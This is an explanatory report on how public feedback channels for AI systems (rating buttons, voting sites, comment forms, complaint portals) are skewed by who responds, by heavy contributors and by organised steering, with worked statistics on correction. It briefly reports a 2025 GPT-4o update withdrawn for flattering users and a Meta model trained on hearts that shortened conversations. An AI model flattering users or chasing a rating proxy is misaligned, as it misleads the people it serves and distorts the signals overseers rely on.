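# Participation bias and capture in continuous public feedback on AI systems

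## How feedback from the public reaches an AI system

Companies that build AI systems, and some of the public bodies that oversee them, collect the public's opinions of those systems through continuous feedback channels. These channels have no closing date, and their operators use the results repeatedly. The best-known example is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. Developers use the feedback to train models, choose between versions, and revise their published rules on how a model should behave.

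Giving feedback is voluntary, and most people don't do it. Those who do may think differently from those who don't, and the resulting error is called participation bias. An organised group can also try to shift the result. Capture occurs when such a group gains lasting control of the feedback channel and its interests differ from those of the people the channel should represent.

### Where people can leave an opinion

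Rating buttons sit inside the product. ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs. In Meta AI, the chatbot of Facebook's owner Meta, a user can also hold a finger on an answer and leave a heart. Hardly any answer gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's study of how to train a model on those hearts, counted them on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. (That is a share of messages, so it does not reveal how many people ever leave a heart.)

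People also judge answers without pressing a button. They type "great job", or they rephrase a request because the reply missed the point. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations message by message. More than half of users' messages in the later turns contained such feedback, and praise was rare.

Public voting sites ask visitors to compare answers. The largest example here is Arena, which began as a student project at UC Berkeley and was called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, far above Meta's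 rate for hearts, but many people visit Arena in order to vote.

In 2025 LMArena told its users that their votes had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in that being true, because it has sold evaluations to AI developers since September 2025. Its own product Max is a more concrete case. Max sends each question to one of several models and, according to the company, is based on more than 5 million votes.

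Comment forms invite people to write about the rules an AI system is meant to follow. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists feedback forms and public criticism among the things that have changed the text.

Complaint lines send reports to a public authority. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) runs a portal where members of the public and developers can confidentially report "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models, as described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* section requires the state's attorney general to offer a page for complaints about any AI system, and the attorney general currently takes them on a privacy complaint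 form. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told FedScoop that complaints help it decide where to investigate, but would not say whether it was using them to investigate any particular AI service.

### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

When a user presses thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, the company may collect the conversation along with the rating. OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user had earlier opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes its link to the user's ID before using it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* If a user of Google's Gemini chatbot has switched off the setting that saves activity and then sends feedback, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows Google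 to collect the last 24 hours of that user's chats as context.

These terms probably affect who rates. A person who opted out for privacy has a good reason never to press the button. Removing the link to the user's ID is sensible, but anyone who wants to know how many people gave a thousand ratings has to count them before that step.

The operator may then filter out ratings that are spam or that punish the model for properly refusing a dangerous request. Meta's researchers tried to remove the second kind with a small safety classifier, but this helped little. They then left the data largely unfiltered, including hostile ratings, and relied on a separate safety score later in training to offset the damage.

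In the usual method, the developer uses the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how users would react to an answer. The ratings cannot steer training directly because training produces huge numbers of new answers that no user will ever see. Meta assembled a million examples and labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Hearts were so rare that the researchers raised their share to 10% of the examples. For each answer, the reward model outputs a probability *p* of a heart. Its error is −log *p* if the answer received a heart and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not. The reward model is trained to reduce the total error, to which a confident wrong guess adds far more than a hesitant one.

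Here, a thumbs-down has the same effect as no rating, because both are labeled 0. That label covers users who hated the answer, users who liked it and closed the app, and users who never knew the heart existed. A developer who trains on both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings avoids this confusion, but still has to decide what to do with the answers that nobody rated.

The next step is preference training, which adjusts the chatbot to produce more of what raters approved and less of what they rejected. In Meta's version, the chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for straying too far from where it had started. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and Meta tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the hearts. The operator chooses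 the weight for the hearts, and so decides how much the public's clicks count.

Some methods leave out the reward model and train directly on the rated answers, making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. This is simpler but not obviously safer, since Liu and colleagues found that it can make a model worse.

Before release, the developer tests the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks: automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares it with the old one. That comparison includes the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ratings can therefore be used both to train a model and to test it, and if the people who rate are unusual in some way, the test will miss the same problems as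 the training. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because its A/B results were good, although some of the company's expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

In Meta's A/B test, giving heart reactions a weight of 0.3 raised the rate of hearts by 28%, which is only about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, and lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%.

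### From a written comment to a rule

A comment on the Model Spec, such as a complaint that the rules on political satire are unclear, goes through a slower process in which people read it. OpenAI lists "public issues and feedback" as one of four regular sources of revisions, along with problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI credits many past changes to feedback forms, public critiques and organised consultations without saying how much each contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much influence a form comment usually has.

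*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) documents one consultation in more detail. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Because OpenAI chose the participants, the consultation was not open to everyone, but its later steps show what can happen to an opinion after it is collected. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and wrote down their reasons. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

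Where the two differed, a researcher or another model drafted a change to the rules. Internal reviewers weighed the drafts against product plans, safety policy and dangers that no single conversation could reveal, such as mass political persuasion. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI warned that rules with higher authority were less likely to change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this exercise led to several improvements in the September 2025 revision.

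Someone has to turn an opinion into a proposal, and someone else has to accept it. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its finished proposals reflected what they meant. Clicks skip these steps and are simply added up, so each counts the same whether or not there was a good reason for it, whereas a comment can persuade a reader. Numbers are therefore less decisive for comments, but a reviewer who sees the same complaint five hundred times will still notice.

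### What operators disclose

Developers disclose much more about how they may use feedback than about how they have used it. The privacy pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow the company to use rated conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirmed in April 2025 that thumbs ratings help train its models, and the company wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant, from March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and relevance. In its entry for the GPT-5.5 Instant update two months later, OpenAI promises easier reading and better pacing but does not say whether ratings contributed to these changes. None of these announcements includes the weight of the ratings or the number of people who gave them. Meta's researchers did publish the weights they used for feedback, but they removed the numbers from the chart that compares predicted with actual hearts.

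People who use a chatbot at work may also be underrepresented in its training data, more so at some companies than at others. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. For Anthropic's business products, Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* lists clicking thumbs up or thumbs down as one way a chat can become available for training.

Public authorities can be even less open. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the law behind the state's portal, exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that lawmakers and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and the public will get a report from the emergency services office starting in 2027.

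### Unequal, unrepresentative or steered

Imagine an assistant with 10 million weekly users, of whom 70% are satisfied. Each person who responds rates it once a week, thumbs-up if satisfied and thumbs-down if not. (On a real product some people would rate dozens of answers a day. The once-a-week rule keeps them out of the arithmetic.)

Participation inequality is the concentration of contributions among a small share of those who could contribute. It does not distort the approval rate if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate. For example, if 70% of 10 million users are satisfied and 1% of each group responds, the channel receives 70,000 thumbs-up and 30,000 thumbs-down. The resulting 70% approval rate is correct, even though 9.9 million people stay silent.

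Now let the dissatisfied respond twice as often, at 2%. They send 60,000 ratings, and approval drops to 54% although nobody has cheated and nobody's opinion has changed. This is participation bias. Write *s* for the share of satisfied users, *a* for their response rate and *b* for the response rate of the others:

observed approval = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The rates *a* and *b* affect the result only through their ratio. If the operator makes the button bigger and both rates rise tenfold, the channel collects 1.3 million ratings a week, but the result is still 54%.

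Users can also steer feedback deliberately. If response rates are again equal at 1%, and 10,000 users (one in a thousand) who would otherwise have kept quiet agree to press thumbs-down every week, whatever they think of the answers, approval falls from 70% to 64%.

| Situation | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of everyone responds | 70,000 | 30,000 | 70% |
| 1% of the satisfied, 2% of the dissatisfied respond | 70,000 | 60,000 | 54% |
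| 1% of everyone responds, plus a group of 10,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 | 64% |

An operator who sees only the last column can't tell bias from steering, and the two need very different remedies. Correcting bias requires information about the users who didn't respond, while detecting a campaign requires information about how the respondents are connected. Low participation does no harm by itself in this example, but it makes steering easier. If 10% of all users responded, the same 10,000 people would shift approval by less than one point.

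### What changes when a channel never closes

In an ordinary consultation, everyone comments on the same draft during a set period, and the comments are counted once. With a permanent channel, the system can change while people are still commenting on it. Between 22 January and 16 March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced four changes to the personality or style of ChatGPT's Instant models. A complaint about tone from early January predates all four changes, and an average of feedback over the whole period doesn't describe any version that people used.

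Each update also changes the feedback that follows it. Han and colleagues noticed that users tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye. The version they had trained most heavily on hearts wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. If Meta trained its next reward model on ratings of that version, the ratings would come from conversations that the previous reward model had already helped shorten.

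Organised groups also benefit when feedback has no closing date. A campaign can put pressure on a permanent channel, look at the next release and try something else, whereas a consultation gives it one attempt and it finds out afterwards whether that worked. Public voting sites are an obvious target because they publish their rankings.

Individuals also get tired of giving feedback. Suppose that half of the imaginary assistant's 30,000 dissatisfied raters conclude that nobody is listening and stop rating, while the satisfied raters continue. Measured approval rises to 82%, although the share of users who are satisfied is still 70%. If the operator released an update that month, the rise will probably be credited to the update.

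## Measuring who gives feedback and who stops

A feedback channel lets one person rate many times, so a thousand ratings can come from a thousand people or from fifty. To find out how many people rated, the operator needs a log of who rated and when, with a stable code in place of each name.

### Concentration among ten users

Suppose ten people use a chatbot for a month and leave 40 ratings between them.

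| User | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 20 |

Eight of the ten users rated at least once, so the share who ever respond is 80%. This share is far lower among real chatbot users. The top 10% is one user, J, who gave 20 of the 40 ratings, or 50%. Ten users are too few to have a top 1%, but on a channel with 50,000 users it would be the 500 who rate most, and their share is calculated the same way.

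The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, puts the whole distribution into one number. It is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person contributes everything. Sort the *n* users from least to most active, and write *x*₁ for the least active user's count and *x*ₙ for the most active user's:

G = 2(1·*x*₁ + 2·*x*₂ + … + *n*·*x*ₙ) / (*n* × total) − (*n* + 1)/*n*

For the ten users the sum in brackets is 345, so G = 690/400 − 1.1 = 0.625.

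The Palma ratio divides the share of the top 10% by the share of the bottom 40%. J gave 50% of the ratings and users A to D gave 5%, so the ratio is 10. The Palma ratio is easier to interpret than the Gini because two quite different distributions can have the same Gini.

Neither measure copes well with silent users. Once 40% of users never rate, the Palma ratio divides by zero. The Gini still has a value, but not an informative one. If *p* is the share of users who rate and Gᵣ is the Gini among raters only, then the Gini among all users is

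G = 1 − *p*(1 − Gᵣ)

Without A and B, the Gini of the ten-user table falls to 0.53, which the formula converts back to 0.625, allowing for rounding. At a more realistic *p* of 1%, G is at least 0.99 even if every rater rates exactly once, so it only reflects how few people respond. It is better to report the share of users who rate and, separately, how concentrated the ratings are among them.

The same log can show whether the concentration matters. Say J always presses thumbs-down and the other seven raters always press thumbs-up. Approval is 50% if the operator counts ratings and 88% if the operator counts people. Where the two figures agree, the heavy raters are not moving the result, however high the Gini is. (A and B are missing from both figures, and their silence can cause an error of its own.)

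### News comments and discussion forums

Comment sections and forums have a much longer record than public feedback on AI systems. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. On average, the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 14.99%. Concentration was highest for political news and rose with an article's popularity. It also rose in the weeks before the 2012 presidential election and the 2016 impeachment of President Park Geun-hye. If AI feedback follows the same pattern, the most active contributors' share of it will be highest when the feedback channel gets the most attention.

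To find out who causes the inequality, Kim and Noh calculated each user's relative mean deviation, which is the user's comment count minus the average, divided by the average. The top 1% scored between 23 and 30, so they wrote 24 to 31 times as many comments as the average commenter. Other active groups scored about 3, and most of the rest were near zero. Kim and Noh conclude that the inequality arises because a few people over-contribute, not because the majority disengages.

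That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. The score has no upper limit, but it can't fall below −1 because nobody can write fewer than zero comments. In the ten-user table, J scores (20 − 4)/4 = 4 and the two silent users score −1 each. Positive and negative scores always cancel across all users. The heaviest users will therefore seem responsible for almost any lopsided distribution. The Naver data also leave out people who never comment. The figures do establish that the top 1% comment far more than even other frequent commenters, which is useful because an operator can review a few hundred accounts individually.

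The heavy commenters were also less civil. Kim and Noh trained a language model to label comments as civil, uncivil or hateful. It labelled 15% of comments from the most active 1% of commenters as hateful and 40% as civil. For the least active 40% of commenters, the shares were 6% and 61%. Anyone who reads the comments without accounting for who wrote them will think the commenters are angrier than most of them are.

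Other forums show similar concentration. On two Reddit forums for LGBT people, the top 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of the comments over 14 months in 2016 and 2017, and the top 10% wrote 66.8%. Only about 3% of subscribers commented in an average month. In *Discursive Equality and Everyday Talk Online*, Graham and Wright (2014) studied the forum of MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer finance site with more than 25 million posts. They counted 2,052 "super-posters", people with more than 2,000 posts each, who made up 0.4% of the listed users and wrote 47% of the posts. Nearly 200,000 users posted once.

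### Testing the 90-9-1 rule

According to a popular rule of thumb that has circulated since 2006, 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% make nearly all the contributions. If this were true, an operator could predict the number of contributors from the number of users alone.

*The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) tested the rule on support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. Of the 63,990 registered members, the busiest 1% wrote 73.6% of the posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7% and everyone else wrote 1.7%. These figures fit the rule's claim that a few members write most of the posts, but they can't test its group sizes, because the study itself divided the members into groups of 1%, 9% and 90%. In fact, 19.4% of the members posted at least once, about twice as many as the rule predicts.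 The smoking forum also supplied 89% of all the posts. On the other three forums, the top 1% wrote between 59% and 63%.

Measured participation on GitHub, where programmers share code, depends on which users are counted, because the same programmer can contribute to their own projects and only bookmark or copy popular ones. *Participation Inequality and the 90-9-1 Principle in Open Source* (Gasparini, Clarisó and colleagues, 2020) sorted users by the most demanding thing they did in 2018. Among 10,000 randomly chosen users, 82% made a substantial contribution, such as adding code. Among the people active on 500 random projects, 23% did. On the 500 most popular projects, 2% made a substantial contribution, 10% commented or reported problems, and 87% only bookmarked or copied the project, which is close to the 90-9-1 rule.

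Participation can be much higher in small groups. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group of 774 members in which 59.7% took part, although ten people wrote 35% of the comments. In *Social Support Patterns of Middle-Aged and Older Adults*, only six of the 35 people who used an exercise app were lurkers.

| Where | Counted among | Busiest | Their share |
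|---|---|---|---|
| Health forums (van Mierlo) | registered members | 1% | 73.6% |
| The same forums | members who posted | 5% | 73.6% |
| Two Reddit forums | people who commented | 10% | 66.8% |
| Naver News (Kim and Noh) | people who commented | 10% | 50.1% |
| MoneySavingExpert (Graham and Wright) | listed users | 0.4% | 47% |
| Narcolepsy group | all members | 1.3% | 35% |

The first two rows describe the same 641 people, who are 1% of the members but 5% of those who ever posted. A concentration figure therefore means little unless the operator also states who is in the denominator. The figure also depends on the period measured, because almost every rater rates only once in a single day, and habitual raters take months to build up many more ratings than the rest. The 90-9-1 rule describes large, popular places with mostly passing visitors fairly well, but it cannot replace a count.

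### Who presses the buttons on AI systems

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) provides one of the few detailed counts of user feedback on an AI system. It sampled 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant between 10 March and 11 May 2025. They had about 6,300 conversations with it, containing some 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 turns (0.6%) across about 120 conversations (2%). At most about 120 of the 372 developers, just under a third, can have rated anything, because each conversation belongs to one developer. The two percentages don't give the exact share. The sample also excluded everyone with ten requests or fewer, roughly the less active half of users, so the rate among all users may be lower still.

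A count per person is more informative. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) used Mozilla data on how often about 7,600 people reported videos that YouTube had recommended to them. Sixty per cent reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, while 3.9% reported at least one in 100. Reporting took several clicks, and many people probably just skipped videos they disliked.

Users can give far more feedback when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes the deployment of an AI agent for clinical genomic analysis, during which 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations. Even the least responsive participant did so six times in nine conversations. Eleven study participants don't represent the general public, but the contrast with 2% is so large that the low rates on ordinary feedback buttons are probably due in part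 to how operators ask.

People often end the chat without comment once they have what they want, so praise made up only 1.25% of users' messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of the Google developers' prompts, and it rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that people who give Claude a thumbs up or down may lean towards both extremes.

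In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. ChatGPT had launched half a year earlier, and about 15% of American adults had tried it. They recruited through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, and mainly sought people who had already given feedback. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 55% lived in Europe outside the United Kingdom. These figures can't show that young men rate more often than others, because the survey was not a random sample of users and early ChatGPT users were mostly young men.

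Comparisons within the sample are a little safer. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (Cramér's V = 0.17), and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment (0.15). Both associations were weak, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Region had a slightly stronger association with written comments, at 0.19. Otherwise the types of feedback were spread fairly evenly across demographic groups. *Demographic and Indication-Specific Characteristics Have Limited Association With Social Network Engagement* reports a similar pattern among 24,954 members of four health support groups. An operator who checks only age and gender could therefore miss the larger difference, which may be between heavy and light users.

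People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe problems with their own use of ChatGPT or report faults. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Among the 78 respondents who had not used any feedback features, the most common reason, given by 35%, was that they did not know the features existed, which a more visible button would help address.

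Of the respondents who used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, which is hard to believe when Google's developers rated 2% of their conversations. Some of the gap must exist because Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who give feedback, but people may also overestimate how often they do it. Logs are better evidence than memory of how often people give feedback, although surveys are better for studying their motives.

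### Following people over time

The number of raters can fall because people leave the product, keep using it but stop rating, or because fewer newcomers arrive. To separate these causes, an operator can group people into cohorts by the month of their first rating and follow each cohort. Suppose 1,000 people first rate the imaginary assistant in January, once each.

| | First rating was thumbs-up | First rating was thumbs-down |
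|---|---|---|
| Rated in January | 600 | 400 |
| Still use the assistant in April | 540 | 320 |
| Still rate in April | 270 | 80 |

Dissatisfied users left the product at twice the rate of satisfied users (20% against 10%). Among those who stayed, half of the satisfied users still rate, but only a quarter of the dissatisfied users do. If nobody changes their mind, the cohort's measured approval rises from 60% in January to 77% in April.

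The operator can check whether the assistant got better by looking up the January ratings of the 350 people who still rate in April. Those ratings were already 77% positive, so the whole rise comes from people dropping out. If they had been 65% positive, 12 points of the rise would have reflected a real change in how these people rated the assistant.

Nam and colleagues ran a simple version of this comparison at Google. They calculated the average tone of each developer's prompts over four weeks and checked who came back in the next four. Developers with a more positive tone were slightly more likely to return. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who came back, and the result does not show that frustration made people leave. Even so, this pattern is a problem for an operator because the remaining users will seem happier than the original group.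 Because the researchers used prompts instead of ratings, they could include developers who never clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. However, they tracked who stopped using the tool, not who kept using it but stopped rating.

Analysts can easily declare a rater lost too early. Google's developers gave about one rating for every two people in nine weeks, so two months without a rating is weak evidence that someone has stopped. For a channel like that, a quarter is a more sensible period to use, and a year may be better. Cohorts also need to be compared at the same time since first rating, because people who first rated in March have had less time to stop than those who began in January.

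Many people contribute once and may never have intended to do more. For example, many people use the MoneySavingExpert forum to get advice, and some of its one-time posters probably came with a single question. A steep fall in participation after the first rating is therefore normal, but it is a warning sign if the fall differs between groups, such as satisfied and dissatisfied users or speakers of different languages.

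Some volunteers may stop because their comments seem to have no effect. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, 11% had received any follow-up, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that their concerns had been addressed. The survey did not track whether they wrote again, but an operator could test whether replies matter by replying to a random half of the people who comment and counting how many in each half comment again.

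### When a few voices are enough

Concentration does little harm when contributors report facts that someone can check. If one security researcher finds that a chatbot reveals other users' data, the operator has to fix it, however many other people report it. Popular GitHub projects similarly depend on about 2% of the people around them, and people don't generally conclude that the code is biased against the rest.

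Heavy contributors can also be helpful and civil. Graham and Wright read 1,699 posts by 25 of the super-posters on MoneySavingExpert. Most were replies to other people, and about a fifth gave advice or other help, often to less frequent users. Few of the 25 attacked others or tried to silence them. *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (2016) found only a weak link between how much people post and how good their posts are, so the most active users supply most of the good posts because they write most of the posts overall.

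The Naver commenters show that this depends on the place. A forum about saving money rewards people who know the rules on refunds, while a comment section under political news doesn't reward knowledge in the same way. Even on friendly forums, regulars may influence how others talk. Wright (2018), in *The impact of ‘super-participants’ on everyday political talk*, found that they affected political discussion on a forum devoted to other things.

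Whether a few contributors are enough depends on how the operator uses their feedback. A handful of people can compile a list of faults, but they cannot provide a representative score for how friendly or politically fair a chatbot seems, because each rating counts as a vote and the most frequent raters have the most votes. Even a list of faults will miss problems that the contributors do not encounter themselves. For example, ten excellent testers who all write in English will not find an error that appears only in Polish.

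## Correcting for people who do not respond

Suppose that in one week 0.8% of the imaginary assistant's satisfied users and 1.6% of its dissatisfied users rate it, giving 56,000 thumbs-up and 48,000 thumbs-down. Because dissatisfied users respond twice as often, as before, measured approval is 53.8% instead of the true 70%. A random sample of 104,000 people would have a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, so an operator who treats the ratings as a random sample will be very sure of a figure that is 16 points too low.

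### What 104,000 ratings are worth

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng split the error of any such average into three factors:

observed average − true average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of users who respond, σ is the standard deviation of opinion among all users, and ρ is the correlation between responding and being satisfied. The identity is algebraic, so it needs no assumptions about how people decide to respond. Each user is assigned a 1 for responding or a 0 for not responding, and a second number, 1 if satisfied or 0 if dissatisfied. The error equals the covariance of the two numbers divided by *f*. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, √(*f*(1 − *f*)) and σ, so dividing by *f* gives ρσ√((1 − *f*)/*f*).

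For the assistant, *f* is 0.0104, so the middle factor is 9.75. With 70% satisfied, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.458. The correlation is only −0.036, but multiplying the three factors gives −0.036 × 9.75 × 0.458 = −0.161, which accounts for the whole 16-point error.

The effective sample size is the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as these ratings. A random sample of *n* people has an average squared error of about σ²/*n*. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's formula and solving for *n* gives

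*n* = *f* / ((1 − *f*)ρ²) = 0.0105 / 0.00131 ≈ 8

The 104,000 ratings are therefore about as accurate as asking eight users at random, and ten times as many ratings in the same proportion would be no more accurate. A smaller gap between the groups' response rates helps a great deal, but even a slight gap greatly reduces accuracy. If dissatisfied users were only 10% more likely to respond (0.88% against 0.8%), approval would show as 68%, and the resulting 82,400 ratings would be about as accurate as asking 500 users at random.

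Meng estimated the correlation between answering a large 2016 election survey and voting for Donald Trump at about −0.005. At that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, is only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

An operator can't calculate ρ from the ratings alone, because they come only from people who responded. The calculation requires outside knowledge of the true average, which is available for elections and very little else.

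### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Survey estimates of vaccination can be checked because health authorities counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three American surveys with the official record. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 answers a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. Its effective sample size in April was below 10. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 answers per round was 14 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos poll, with about 1,000 respondents, was about 4 points off, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

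The small poll did better because Ipsos recruited people by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access. Its small size was not an advantage in itself, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked were also inaccurate. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Most of the surveys with a clear error overestimated vaccination.

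The reply *Big data, big problems* (2021) accepts that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination, but objects that the survey was meant to track trends and local differences. Many operators likewise use ratings to compare one month with the last. *Who's in Charge?* similarly treats trends in Claude's thumbs data as informative but warns against comparing the absolute rates with general traffic.

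The trend in measured approval is reliable only while the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users stay in proportion. If the assistant improves and 75% of users are satisfied, measured approval rises from 53.8% to 60%, which is roughly the right increase. But it can rise just as much if dissatisfied users merely get tired of rating. Bradley and colleagues found that the two big surveys got the trend wrong, since their errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May.

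### Why online reviews form a J

People with strong opinions respond more often than people with mild ones. On Amazon in 2005, between 72% and 78% of ratings for books, DVDs and videos were four or five stars. A smaller group of people gave one star, and hardly anyone chose the middle. A bar chart of these ratings, from one star to five, is shaped like a J. Even the ratings for products that averaged about three stars had this shape, so almost none of the people who rated those products gave a rating near the average.

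To find out whether tastes are that extreme, researchers had everyone in a group rate the same music CD. Most ratings fell in the middle instead of forming a J. Only 3% of the group gave five stars and 7% gave one, and the average was well below the CD's average on Amazon.

The researchers traced the difference to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy what they expect to like, so many who would have given low ratings never buy the product. Among buyers, those who are delighted or angry are more likely to write a review. The test covered only one CD, but both mechanisms probably affect chatbots too, since people who dislike an assistant tend to stop using it and those who get an adequate answer have little reason to rate it.

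Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons hide the fact that people with strong feelings respond more often, because the buttons have no middle option. Suppose 10% of users are delighted, 60% are content, 20% are mildly annoyed and 10% are furious. If only the delighted and the furious respond, and at the same rate, approval is 50%, although 70% of users are satisfied. The 50% measures the balance of strong feelings, which is useful to know but differs from overall satisfaction.

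The error can also go in either direction. About 76% of the Claude ratings in *Who's in Charge?* from October 2024 were thumbs-up. That figure does not show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to rate.

### Weighting by known groups

The standard correction is to compare the people who responded with the whole population and give more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose half of the assistant's users are under 35, and 80% of them are satisfied, compared with 60% of the older half. If 0.5% of younger users and 2% of older users respond, regardless of their opinion, the raw satisfaction rate is 64%. The operator calculates satisfaction separately for each age group and averages the two rates according to the groups' true sizes, which gives the correct rate of 70%.

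Now suppose the response rate depends on opinion, as in the running example, with 0.8% of satisfied users and 1.6% of dissatisfied users responding in both age groups.

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Truly satisfied | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up | 32,000 | 24,000 | 56,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 16,000 | 32,000 | 48,000 |
| Approval shown | 66.7% | 42.9% | 53.8% |
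| After weighting by age | | | 54.8% |

Weighting by age recovers only one of the missing sixteen points. It corrects the mix of ages, which was only slightly off, but not the approval figure within each age group, which is also wrong. Weighting by country instead would give the same result. The method assumes that within each group, people who respond have the same opinions as those who don't, as *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) points out for election polls.

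Weighting can also make the estimate less accurate. If younger users in the table responded twice as often as shown, their higher satisfaction would partly offset the bias, and raw approval would be 57.9%. Weighting by age would remove that offset and bring the figure back down to 54.8%.

Surveys with far better information about their respondents have the same problem. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by age, sex, race, education and state, and its estimate was still 14 points off. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a survey of 60,000 Americans from the 2024 election, in which respondents were matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The survey still underestimated Trump's support. Its 4,222 answers from Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 19 people would, although the 4,222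 include people who didn't vote, which makes the bias look somewhat larger.

How badly weighting fails depends on the question, because the same respondents can be a fair sample for one question and a poor one for another. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimates that the correlation between people's willingness to respond and their answers in a 2024 American election study was 0.47 for satisfaction with life but 0.14 for views on how the economy had done.

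### Weighting by the chance of responding

An operator can estimate each user's probability of responding, rather than sort users into a few groups, and weight each rating by the inverse of that probability. A rating from someone with a 1-in-100 chance of responding counts as 100 ratings, because it also represents 99 similar people who did not respond. With the true probabilities, the method gives the correct totals. Dividing 56,000 satisfied ratings by 0.008 gives 7 million satisfied users, and dividing 48,000 dissatisfied ratings by 0.016 gives 3 million dissatisfied users.

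The operator has to estimate those probabilities from what the logs record about everyone, such as country, frequency of use or the topic of the conversation. The logs do not record satisfaction, so the method assumes that two users who look alike in the logs are equally likely to respond, even if only one of them is satisfied. It also assumes that everyone has some chance of responding, which is false if, for example, a voice version of the assistant has no buttons. Meng also warns that a small error in a very low probability can give one person an enormous weight.

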